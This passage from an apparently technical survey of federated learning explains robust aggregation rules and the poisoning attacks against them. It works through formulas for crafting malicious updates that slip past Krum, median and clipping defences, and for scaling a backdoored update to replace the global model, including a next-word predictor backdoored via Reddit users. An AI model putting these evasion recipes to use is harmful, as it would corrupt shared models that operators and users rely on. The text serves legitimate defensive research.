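Krum compares whole updates by distance, which works well with one parameter but badly with millions. Suppose a model has $d$ = 1,000,000 parameters, and honest updates vary independently in each parameter around their mean, with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.001$. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2 = 2$, which is large because small random differences add up over a million parameters.

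If a malicious client sends the honest mean with 0.9 added to one parameter, its squared distance from an honest update is about $d\sigma^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.81$. Two honest updates are about 2 apart by the same measure, so the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, and Krum will choose it. This moves one parameter by 900 standard deviations. The possible change grows with the size of the model, in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$.

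*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) pointed out this gap in the early rules and explained why it matters for neural networks. A neural network's loss has many low points, and some give much worse models than others. An adversary who can push a few weights far enough can steer training into a bad one, and training will still converge, as the theorems guarantee. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, an attack of this kind severely damaged models trained under the earlier rules.

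The remedy in the same paper is *Bulyan*, which combines both approaches:

1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the winner each time, until it has $\theta = n-2f$ updates.
2. For each parameter, it takes the median of the $\theta$ values and averages the $\beta = \theta - 2f$ values nearest to that median.

Step 1 removes whole updates that are far from the others, and step 2 removes individual outlying values. Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f+3$, so the five-client example is too small for it. With seven clients, one of them malicious, $\theta$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 3. Suppose step 1 kept the five updates from the example, including −20. Their median is 1.0, the three nearest values are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.8, and the result is their average, 0.97.

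Bulyan tolerates only about half as many malicious clients as Krum and discards much of the honest clients' work. Its accuracy in the unattacked CIFAR-10 comparison was 81.1%. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) proposed a variant, multi-Bulyan, that learns almost as fast as averaging when nearly all clients are honest. Bulyan also doesn't fully prevent attacks, because an adversary can shift every parameter a little instead of one parameter a lot, which is the idea behind the attack in *A Little Is Enough* (2019).

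### The geometric median

The mean is the point with the smallest sum of *squared* distances to the updates, so a distant update pulls on it harder. The *geometric median* drops the square. It is the point $z$ that minimises

$$g(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \lVert z - u_i\rVert ,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is client $i$'s weight. Each update now pulls with a strength equal to its weight, however far away it is. With one parameter and equal weights, this is the ordinary median, 1.0 in the example. The result stays bounded as long as malicious clients hold less than half of the total weight.

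Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, chose this rule because it can work with *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server the sum of the updates but no individual one. The median and Krum need to see each update. The geometric median has no formula that gives it directly, but the server can approach it through a series of weighted averages, in a method the paper calls RFA:

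1. The server broadcasts its current guess $z$.
2. Each client computes the weight $\beta_i = \alpha_i / \max(\nu, \lVert z - u_i \rVert)$, where $\nu$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
3. The protocol returns $\sum_i \beta_i u_i / \sum_i \beta_i$, which becomes the next guess.

In the example, if the server starts from the plain mean of −3.14, its next three guesses are −0.17, 0.72 and 0.87. Pillutla and colleagues stop after three steps, so each round needs three times as much communication as averaging.

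They tested RFA on handwritten characters and lines from Shakespeare's plays. In one attack, corrupted devices sent updates chosen to turn the average into its negative. Averaging diverged in nearly every case, even with only 1% of devices corrupted, while RFA kept learning. When the corrupted devices instead trained on corrupted data, RFA helped a linear model but made little difference to neural networks.

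RFA's weak point is step 2, where each client computes its own weight. Pillutla and colleagues assume that corrupted devices may send a false update but otherwise follow the protocol, and they note that no method built on secure averages in this way can withstand clients that break the protocol. This assumption is reasonable for faulty hardware and poisoned data but hard to defend for model poisoning, since an adversary who can rewrite the update can usually rewrite the weight as well. The weights $\alpha_i$ also depend on how much data each client has, so a client that exaggerates this figure could hold more than half of the total weight.

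The geometric median also relies on distance. If ten of 100 clients sent updates that were extremely far away along one parameter, they would shift the geometric median of the million-parameter model above by about 110 standard deviations in that parameter. The coordinate-wise median would shift by only about 0.14 standard deviations. However, the adversary could cause that small shift in all million parameters at once, for a total shift of about 140 standard deviations. The two rules allow roughly the same total error, but only the geometric median lets the adversary concentrate it in one parameter.

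### Norm clipping

Clipping keeps the average and limits the size of what goes into it. The server picks a threshold $\tau$ and scales down any update whose length exceeds it:

$$A(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\right).$$

With $\tau = 1.5$, the −20 in the example becomes −1.5, the honest updates stay as they are, and the average is 0.56. The model moves in the right direction, but at about half the proper speed. Each client can now contribute at most $\tau/n$ to the average.

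Clipping doesn't change the direction of an update, so the malicious client still subtracts 0.3 from the average in every round that includes it. Clipping also depends on a good choice of $\tau$. With $\tau = 5$, the example's average is −0.14, which is in the wrong direction. With $\tau = 0.5$, the honest updates shrink too, and the average is only 0.3. Shejwalkar and colleagues list no theoretical guarantee for clipping, but in their comparison without attacks it matched plain averaging at 86.6% accuracy.

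### What the rules cost

| Rule | Result in the example | Most malicious clients out of 100 | Server's work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.14 | 0 | $nd$ |
| Median | 1.0 | 49 | $nd \log n$ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 49 | $nd \log n$ |
| Krum | 1.0 | 48 | $n^2(d + \log n)$ |
| Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$, scored once | 1.075 | 49 | $n^2(d + \log n)$ |
| Bulyan | needs 7 clients | 24 | $n^2 d$ |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 49 | $nd$ for each of three steps |
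| Clipping, $\tau = 1.5$ | 0.56 | no proven limit | $nd$ |

The factor $n^2$ matters little with ten hospitals, but with 6,500 phones Krum needs about 21 million distances, each computed over all $d$ parameters. Memory may be the harder limit, because a server can add up a mean as updates arrive but has to keep every update for Krum, Bulyan or an exact median. Storing 6,500 updates of 10 million four-byte parameters takes 260 gigabytes.

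### What the early theorems promise

All the early proofs have the same general form. If the malicious share stays below a limit, training converges to somewhere near a good model, and "near" depends on how much honest updates vary. For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues write $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ for the typical distance between one honest client's gradient and the true gradient. They prove that training reaches a region where the true gradient is no longer than $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, with

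$$\eta = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)} .$$

They describe this region as almost flat. But for 100 clients with 10 malicious, $\eta$ is about 21, so the guarantee may end while the true gradient is still about 21 times as large as the noise in one client's gradient. Larger batches reduce the noise and extend the guarantee to smaller gradients.

Yin and colleagues asked how much error is unavoidable. If each of $n$ clients holds $m$ examples, no algorithm can reliably get its error below the order of

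$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\left(\frac{f}{n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ reflects the noise in one client's data, $1/\sqrt{n}$ reflects the benefit of averaging over many clients, and $f/n$ reflects the damage from malicious ones. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the two terms in the bracket are equal, so the attack roughly doubles the error. The trimmed mean achieves this rate for strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and so does the median if each client has enough data.

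These formulas leave out the number of parameters $d$, which makes them look better than they are for neural networks. The full theorem for the median applies only if there are several times more clients than parameters, so a million-parameter model would need more than four million clients per round. The trimmed-mean theorem has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to $d$. The main evidence that these rules work on neural networks is therefore experimental.

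Blanchard et al. and Yin et al. also analysed clients that send one gradient per round, as in FedSGD, and did not cover the many local steps of federated averaging. Pillutla et al. analysed local steps, but only for a model that is linear in fixed features. Their theorem also has to allow for rounds that happen to sample too many corrupted clients. They calculate that if a quarter of all devices are corrupted, each round needs about 700 devices to keep the corrupted ones safely in the minority through 3.3 million rounds.

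All three analyses assume that honest clients' data are IID. Honest updates then differ only by chance and cluster around the right answer, so an update far from the cluster is probably malicious. Blanchard and colleagues note that an operator can make the data IID by drawing each worker's data at random from a common pool. A data centre operator can do this easily because it owns the data and hands it out, but a federated server has no such pool.

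## Malicious updates that pass as honest, and the limit set by unlike data

An attacker can evade outlier-detection rules by keeping its updates inside the cluster of honest ones. When clients' data differ, the honest updates may not form a cluster.

### Shifts smaller than the noise

Honest updates vary even when the data are IID, because each client trains on its own random examples. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* hides in that variation. The attacker first lets its clients train honestly and computes, for each parameter $j$, the mean $\bar u_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of their updates. Every malicious client then sends

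$$u_{\text{mal},j} = \bar u_j - z\,\sigma_j .$$

With IID data, the attacker's own clients are a fair sample of all clients, so it never needs to see an honest update.

How large $z$ can be depends on how many honest clients lie further out. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious and the server takes the median. The malicious value becomes the median if two honest clients lie beyond it, because 26 clients are then at or past that value. The paper sets $z = 1.75$ because 4% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, and 4% of 50 is two. But only 26 of the clients are honest, so $z$ should be about 1.43. An attacker with 10 of the 50 clients would need 16 of the 40 honest ones beyond its value, which limits $z$ to 0.25.

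Such small shifts do harm because they touch every parameter and point the same way in every round. In one test without any defence, all clients shifted every parameter by half a standard deviation, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. In another, where about 20% of clients attacked with $z = 1$, accuracy fell by 28% of its original value under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum.

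Averaging performed best because it diluted the shift among all the clients. The robust rules discard honest updates at the edges and keep the malicious ones, which are nearer the middle. If 12 of 51 clients are malicious, for example, Bulyan's first step keeps 27 updates, which may include all 12 malicious ones.

### Small errors in the wrong direction

In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) exploited a gap in the theorems. The theorems limit the distance between the server's result and the true gradient $g$, but training makes progress only if the two point in roughly the same direction, with an inner product that is not negative. Late in training, $g$ shrinks towards zero while the noise in honest updates does not, so an error within the permitted distance can reverse the model's movement. In their attack, *inner product manipulation*, the malicious clients send $-\epsilon$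 times the average honest update, with $\epsilon$ chosen to suit the aggregation rule.

A large $\epsilon$ works against the median. Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median is then −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean. Xie and colleagues proved that when malicious clients are one short of a majority, they can reverse the expected median for every parameter whose true gradient is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$. For 25 clients, 12 of them malicious, this threshold is 0.29 standard deviations.

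A small $\epsilon$ works against Krum because the malicious updates are identical, so the distance between any two of them is zero. With 11 malicious clients out of 25, Krum scores each update by its distances to its 12 nearest neighbours. A malicious update has 10 identical copies among those neighbours, so its score includes only two nonzero distances, compared with 12 for an honest update.

In the million-parameter model, where honest updates vary independently in each parameter, let $D$ be the typical distance of an honest update from the honest mean. Krum still chooses the malicious update if it lies up to $3.3D$ from that mean. The condition $n > 2f+2$ guarantees that some honest neighbours count towards each score, but they are a weak check here because only two count towards the malicious update's score, while 12 count towards an honest update's. With 10 malicious clients out of 100,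 the limit is $1.1D$.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses both attacks as $\bar g + \zeta a$, where $\bar g$ is the attacker's estimate of the true gradient, $a$ is a direction and $\zeta$ is a size. *A Little Is Enough* sets $a$ to the negative of the standard deviations. Inner product manipulation sets $a$ to $-\bar g$, so $\zeta = 1.1$ gives $-0.1\bar g$.

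### Fitting the attack to the rule, or to the distances

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can do better than by following a fixed formula. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) treats the attack as an optimisation problem. For each parameter, the attacker works out which way the honest updates would move it, then looks for malicious updates that push the server's result as far as possible the other way.

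Against Krum, the attacker starts with a large shift, checks whether Krum would select it, and halves it until Krum does. The other malicious clients send near-copies so that it has close neighbours. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the malicious clients send values just outside the honest range on the wrong side. In the earlier example, with honest updates of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, a malicious value of 0.7 makes the trimmed mean 0.97, as −20 did, but is much harder to spot.

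Two attacks that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed in 2021, Min-Max and Min-Sum, do not require knowledge of the rule. The attacker picks a direction $p$, such as the reverse of the average update, and sends $\bar u + \gamma p$ with the largest $\gamma$ that keeps the result unremarkable. For Min-Max, this means

$$\max_{i}\lVert u_{\text{mal}} - u_i\rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j}\lVert u_i - u_j\rVert ,$$

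where $i$ and $j$ range over honest updates. The malicious update is then no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum instead requires that its squared distances to the honest updates add up to no more than the largest such sum for an honest update.

With IID data in the million-parameter model, both conditions allow a malicious update to lie about $D$ from the mean, as far as an honest one. The limit is looser when clients' data differ. If one client's unusual data put its honest update $3D$ from the others instead of the usual $1.4D$, Min-Sum would let every malicious client shift its update by about $2.8D$.

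### Attacking without collusion

All these attacks are easiest for clients that cooperate. They pool their clean updates to estimate the mean and spread, and usually send identical or nearly identical vectors. That takes a command server and regular traffic between hijacked devices, which a firewall may detect. In the attack that *XFED* introduced in 2026, each malicious client works alone:

1. It trains honestly on its own device's data.
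2. It compares the global models it has received so far and records how much each parameter changed from round to round. It takes the median change and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting vector sets the size of the attack.
3. It moves its honest result that far in the opposite direction and sends it.

Step 2 sets the size using the rule of thumb that, once training has settled, successive global models are about as far apart as two honest clients' models. This approximation was good enough in the experiments, which mostly used IID data and made 20% of clients malicious. On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy by 7 to 81 percentage points, depending on the defence. Only FLTrust, in which the server checks updates against its own small trusted dataset, held up consistently. Fang and colleagues' attack sometimes did more damage to Multi-Krum, as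 expected of an attack tailored to that rule.

*XFED* weakens the argument that the need to coordinate makes large attacks impractical. A defender can no longer count on detecting the attackers' communications or finding a group of identical updates. But the attacker must still break into the devices, and controlling 20% of a million-client federation means breaking into 200,000 of them.

### Looking for a shared direction

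Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence, DnC ("divide and conquer"), based on *spectral filtering*, which looks for the direction in which the updates vary most. Suppose malicious clients shift each of a million parameters by a quarter of a standard deviation. Each shift is too small to detect on its own, but together they form a vector 250 standard deviations long, while honest updates vary by only one standard deviation along that direction. The server doesn't know the direction in advance, but it can find it if enough clients share it, because the updates then vary most along it.

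DnC works as follows:

1. The server picks a random subset of the parameters, because finding the direction over all of them is expensive.
2. It subtracts the mean update and finds the direction along which the remainders vary most.
3. It scores each update by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, and discards the highest scorers. The number it discards depends on its estimate of $f$.
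4. It repeats this with other random subsets and averages the updates that survive every time.

Spectral filtering addresses the weakness of the coordinate-wise rules, whose errors grow with $\sqrt d$. However, the calculation above overstates how well it works, because it assumes that honest updates vary independently in every parameter. Honest clients with similar, unusual data also send updates that share a direction, and DnC may discard them.

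### Why the server needs a memory

A bias that is too small to detect in one round may be obvious over a hundred. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that ignoring the past has a price for any rule. If a share $\delta = f/n$ of clients is malicious, there are simple bowl-shaped problems on which the final loss stays above the minimum by at least the order of

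$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one client's gradient and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. More rounds do not help.

A server needs a record of each client's behaviour across rounds to distinguish a fixed 10% of clients that always send biased updates from a population in which every honest client has a 10% chance of sending an extreme update. It should ignore the extreme values in the first case but include them in the average in the second.

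Karimireddy and colleagues put the record on the clients. Each one keeps a running average of its gradients, called *momentum*, and sends that instead of the latest gradient $g_i$:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i .$$

The running average partly cancels random noise but leaves a constant bias unchanged. With $\beta = 0.9$, the variance of the noise settles at about a nineteenth of its original value, so the standard deviation falls to 23%. A malicious client that avoided detection by staying one standard deviation from the mean is now more than four away. It can move back within one standard deviation, but only by cutting its shift to less than a quarter of its original size.

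The server combines the momentum vectors by *centred clipping*. It starts from a guess $v$, normally the previous round's result, and computes

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

Ordinary clipping limits the length of each update, while centred clipping limits its distance from a reference point, such as the previous result. Suppose the five updates are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and −20, the previous result is 1.0, and the clipping threshold is $\tau = 0.5$. The honest updates differ from 1.0 by −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and the server clips the malicious difference from −21 to −0.5. The average difference is −0.04, so the new result is 0.96, compared with a mean of 1.075 for the honest updates.

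The proof for centred clipping covers up to 10% malicious clients, and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000, so the bound is more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating its size. The experiments were more encouraging. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, of which 5 were malicious, or 11 in the tests of inner product manipulation. Momentum improved nearly every aggregation rule, and centred clipping came closest to matching training without an attack.

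The proof and the method both require the same clients to be malicious in every round. If the malicious clients could change each round, the lower bound would apply to every algorithm, with or without memory. The method also requires clients to store their momentum and participate often, which is practical for hospitals but not for phones.

An attacker can also exploit a server's memory by sending honest updates for a while. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers malicious clients that decide each round whether to poison. Its defence projects the updates onto the two directions of greatest variance and groups those that lie close together. It then identifies the honest group using a few clients that the server knows to be honest. A second pass tries to recover honest updates that the first one treated as noise. The defence needs at least two clients known to be honest, which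 a hospital network might have but an app with anonymous users might not.

### When honest clients disagree

Suppose five honest clients send 1, 1, 1, −2 and −2, and there is no attacker. The mean is −0.2 but the median is 1, so the median moves the model the wrong way. Adding clients or rounds does not remove the error as long as three-fifths of the clients send updates in one direction and the rest send larger updates in the other. Krum has the same problem because it selects the update with the closest neighbours.

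Karimireddy, He and Jaggi tested this on handwritten digits in a second paper, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). They gave each digit only a fraction as many examples as the one before and divided the data unevenly among 20 honest clients. Averaging the clients' updates reached 98.8% accuracy, while taking the median reached 80.4% because the model learned only the two or three most common digits. With IID data, larger batches solve the problem by making honest updates more alike. When clients' data differ, honest updates continue to disagree however large the batch.

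The same paper describes an attack called *Mimic* that exploits this weakness. Every malicious client copies the update of the same honest client in each round. Suppose three honest clients send 1 and three send −2. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is −0.5, which is also the mean. One mimic that copies a 1 moves the median to 1. No filter can identify the mimic by its update alone, because the update is identical to an honest client's. If the honest clients' data were IID, copying would achieve little, since any honest client's update would represent the others fairly well.

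The table gives test accuracy on digits with unlike data. The first two columns come from the test with no attackers, and the last two from a separate test on balanced data with 5 mimics among 25 clients. The paper proposes bucketing as the remedy.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, with bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
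| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Averaging does best against Mimic because the extra copies of one client's update only slightly increase that client's weight, though a single large update would still ruin the average. Centred clipping does nearly as well because it is close to averaging and keeps something from every update, while Krum and the median in effect select one.

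### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

*Bucketing* makes the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule:

1. The server shuffles the $n$ updates at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of $s$ updates, usually two.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It applies the median, Krum or another rule to the bucket averages.

Shuffling the updates 1, 1, 1, −2 and −2 into buckets of two leaves one update on its own. The median of the bucket averages is −0.5 in four-fifths of shuffles and 1 in the rest, so over many rounds it averages −0.2, the true mean.

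Bucketing can raise the share of malicious inputs, because one malicious update spoils its whole bucket. Averaging pairs halves the variance of the honest inputs but can double the malicious share. With 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, there are nine buckets. In about two-thirds of shuffles, the malicious updates land in four different buckets and spoil 44% of the inputs. An attacker can wait for rounds in which the shuffle is unfavorable to the server.

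*Nearest-neighbour mixing*, from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, involves no chance:

1. For each update, the server ranks all updates by their distance from it.
2. It replaces the update with the average of the $n-f$ nearest, counting the update itself.
3. It applies a robust rule to the $n$ mixed updates.

If the server allows for one malicious client among the five, it replaces each update with the average of the four nearest updates, counting the update itself. Each 1 becomes 0.25, and each −2 becomes −0.5. The median of the mixed values is 0.25, which still has the wrong sign, but the error has shrunk from 1.2 to 0.45.

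Allouah and colleagues proved that if a rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$, mixing first gives a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

Like the best possible coefficient, this bound falls towards zero as the share of malicious clients shrinks. For Krum and the median alone, the coefficient stays at around 1 or more even when almost no clients are malicious. The factor of 8 weakens the guarantee at larger shares. With 10 malicious clients in 100, a coefficient of 2.6 would become at most 3.2, so the guarantee does not improve.

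In a test with 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, mixing gave much higher accuracy than bucketing. The clients held MNIST digits, split very unevenly by a Dirichlet draw with $\alpha = 0.1$. Under the worst of five attacks, four rules reached 70% to 79% accuracy with mixing and 36% to 43% with bucketing. Training without an attack reached 98%, so mixing still lost roughly 19 to 28 points. The computation it needs also grows with $n^2 d$, like Krum's, so it suits a few dozen institutions better than thousands of phones.

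### The error that no rule can remove

The mixed values 0.25 and −0.5 are also the two possible honest means when one of the five clients is malicious. The honest mean is 0.25 if the malicious client sent −2, and −0.5 if it sent 1. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so any estimate it makes is off by at least 0.375 in one of them.

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a general lower bound in their bucketing paper. Suppose the honest clients' gradients differ from their average by at most $\zeta^2$ in mean squared distance, and a share $\delta$ of all clients is malicious. Then for any algorithm, there are problems on which the squared length of the final gradient is at least of the order of $\delta\zeta^2$. This minimum error grows with both the malicious share and the disagreement among honest clients, and larger batches or longer training cannot reduce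 it.

A single limit $\zeta^2$ is too simple for many real problems. In the earlier example of client drift, the two honest clients have gradients $w$ and $3(w-4)$. Each differs from their average by $|6-w|$, which grows without limit as $w$ moves away. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the disagreement grow with the gradient. With $S$ for the set of honest clients and $F_S$ for their average loss, they assume

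$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_S(w)\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla F_S(w)\rVert^2 .$$

$G$ covers the disagreement that remains at the best model, where the average gradient is zero, and $B$ covers how much the disagreement grows away from that model. The drift example requires $B$ to be above one half.

Allouah and colleagues proved that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if

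$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

and that the final loss then exceeds the best possible by at least

$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{p}{1-(2+B^2)\,p}, \qquad p = \frac{f}{n} .$$

The first expression is the *breakdown point*, the malicious share at which every guarantee fails. With $B=0$ it is the familiar one half. With $B=1$ it is $1/3$, and with $B=2$ it is $1/6$. The table shows how the second factor of the error, the one that contains $p$, grows on the way there:

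| Malicious share | $B=0$ | $B=1$ | $B=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.50 | no guarantee |
| 30% | 0.75 | 3.00 | no guarantee |

When only some clients have data that bear on a parameter, the breakdown point is where malicious clients equal in number the honest clients with such data, so an honest majority overall is not enough. Suppose one honest client in five photographs kangaroos, and the loss of the other four does not depend on the parameter used to recognise them. The variance of the honest gradients is then four times the square of their average, so $B = 2$. With 60 clients, the breakdown point is reached at 10 malicious and 50 honest. Ten of the honest clients photograph kangaroos, the 10 attackers can push for a different value of the parameter, and the other 40 clients have no evidence either way. The proof uses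 the same construction, with two equal groups whose losses favour different models and a remainder whose losses barely depend on the choice.

Allouah and colleagues also looked for the breakdown in practice by training a linear classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and up to nine malicious ones that reversed the sign of their updates. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, all with nearest-neighbour mixing, failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, whereas earlier theory had put the limit at one half.

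A practical rule may fail before this limit. Robust gradient descent with a rule of coefficient $\kappa$ is guaranteed to converge when $\kappa B^2 < 1$. With 10 malicious clients in 100, the best conceivable rule would satisfy this up to $B = 2.8$, the value at which the breakdown point is 10%. For Multi-Krum, a widely used rule, Bareilles and colleagues showed in 2026 that the coefficient lies between 0.5 and 2.6, which guarantees convergence only up to a $B$ somewhere between 0.6 and 1.4. The breakdown point holds for every algorithm, so raising it requires different assumptions, such as a few clients known to be honest.

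The limit assumes that honest clients still disagree at the best model, which may not hold. If a network is large enough to fit every client's data at once, all honest gradients shrink to zero together and $G = 0$. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach an exact solution despite malicious clients, because any update that stays large stands out. Their proof requires a small $B$, below about 0.4 when 10% of clients are malicious and the constant for the rule's quality is 1. Some disagreements also remain however large the network is, such as when two phone users want different endings to the same sentence.

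## Backdoors and other targeted poisoning

The attacks in the last two sections lower a model's accuracy on inputs in general. An adversary who plants a backdoor wants the model to work well except on inputs the adversary chooses. *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that classifies traffic signs. The adversary picks a *trigger*, such as a yellow square in the corner of the picture, adds it to some training images and relabels them "speed limit". The trained model classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies any sign with the square as a speed limit.

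### Why accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

An operator usually judges a model by its clean accuracy on a test set. Untargeted poisoning lowers that accuracy, but a backdoor leaves it almost unchanged because the test set contains no triggers and the attacker also trains on ordinary data. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer, would expose the backdoor, but only someone who knows the trigger can compute it.

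A backdoor's trigger can be a pattern that the attacker adds to an image or a feature that occurs naturally. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call backdoors with natural triggers *semantic*. Their examples of such triggers include cars with racing stripes and sentences that begin with certain words. They consider semantic backdoors more dangerous than adversarial examples because the attacker doesn't have to modify the input. To make self-driving cars mistake an advertisement for a stop sign, an attacker using adversarial examples would have to alter hundreds of billboards, whereas a backdoor would make every car that runs the model misread the unaltered advertisement.

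Backdoors are also hard to find by inspecting the finished model. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues proved in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) that checking whether a neural network agrees everywhere with a correct reference function is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, and a defender may still find the backdoors that real attackers plant.

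Wang and colleagues also proved that a network with adversarial examples can be backdoored. Take a layer with weights $W$, and suppose that changing its input from $x$ to $x + \varepsilon(x)$ would produce the attacker's answer. The attacker looks for a weight change $\Delta$ that has the same effect on the chosen inputs and none on ordinary ones:

$$\Delta x = W\varepsilon(x) \ \text{ for chosen inputs}, \qquad \Delta x = 0 \ \text{ for ordinary inputs}.$$

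These are linear equations. They have a solution if the layer's inputs for all the examples are linearly independent, and the size of the smallest solution is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of chosen inputs, $\varepsilon$ bounds the size of the perturbations, and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of layer inputs. Small adversarial perturbations therefore imply a small weight change. However, linear independence requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, and few layers are that wide for a dataset of 50,000 images. The theorem explains why large networks have room for backdoors, but it does not predict how big a change a real one needs.

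### Model replacement

A client that simply trains on backdoored data achieves little, because the server averages its update with many honest ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed how one client can overcome the averaging. The attacker trains a backdoored model $w^*$, starting from the global model $w_t$, and multiplies the difference by the factor by which the server will shrink it:

$$u_{\text{mal}} = \frac{m}{m_{\text{mal}}}\,(w^* - w_t).$$

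Here $m_{\text{mal}}$ is the size of the attacker's dataset and $m$ is the total for the round. Putting this update into the server's averaging step gives

$$w_{t+1} = w^* + \sum_{\text{honest } i} \frac{m_i}{m}\,u_i .$$

The new global model is the attacker's model plus the honest clients' contribution. Late in training that contribution is small, because the global model already fits the honest data fairly well and the remaining updates mostly cancel. The attacker therefore doesn't need to see the honest updates.

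Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, one weight of the global model is 0.50, and the attacker wants it to be 0.62. The nine honest updates add up to 0.01. If the attacker sends the difference, 0.12, the weight moves to 0.513. If it sends ten times that, 1.2, the weight moves to 0.621. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise it round by round and check each new global model for the backdoor.

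Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them selected per round. The backdoor made the model classify cars with an unusual feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. The attacker mixed 20 backdoored images into each batch of 64 and used a low learning rate to stay close to the global model. With one malicious client in a single round, the attack success rate jumped to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy on clean images did not drop. Data poisoning without scaling up the malicious update did not implant the backdoor in one round. The success rate was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of only three held-out images, so it provides little evidence of how the model would classify a new striped car.

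They also trained a next-word predictor on the posts of about 80,000 Reddit users, with backdoors that made it complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word. Eight malicious users were enough for an average success rate of 50%, while data poisoning needed at least 400 to match that. Eight in 80,000 is 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues later treated as the realistic maximum for model poisoning.

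A scaled update is very large, which makes it easy to spot if the server can see individual updates. The attacker can include evasion in its training objective:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{ano}},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the loss on ordinary and backdoored data and $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how abnormal the update would look to the server's detector. If the detector checks only size and rejects updates longer than $S$, the attacker can train freely and then scale the difference to exactly that length.

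The replacement model need not contain a trigger. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a client that replaces an adversarially trained global model with an ordinarily trained one. Clean accuracy stays high, but adversarial examples succeed much more often. This is the combined attack that Avent and colleagues had suggested. The attacker usually has no non-robust model to send, since the global model it receives is already robust, so the paper also examines how a few cooperating clients could extract one from the robust model.

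### Clipping, and the reply from rare inputs

Since model replacement depends on a large update, clipping the size of updates is an obvious countermeasure. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike in earlier experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s from the same writers.

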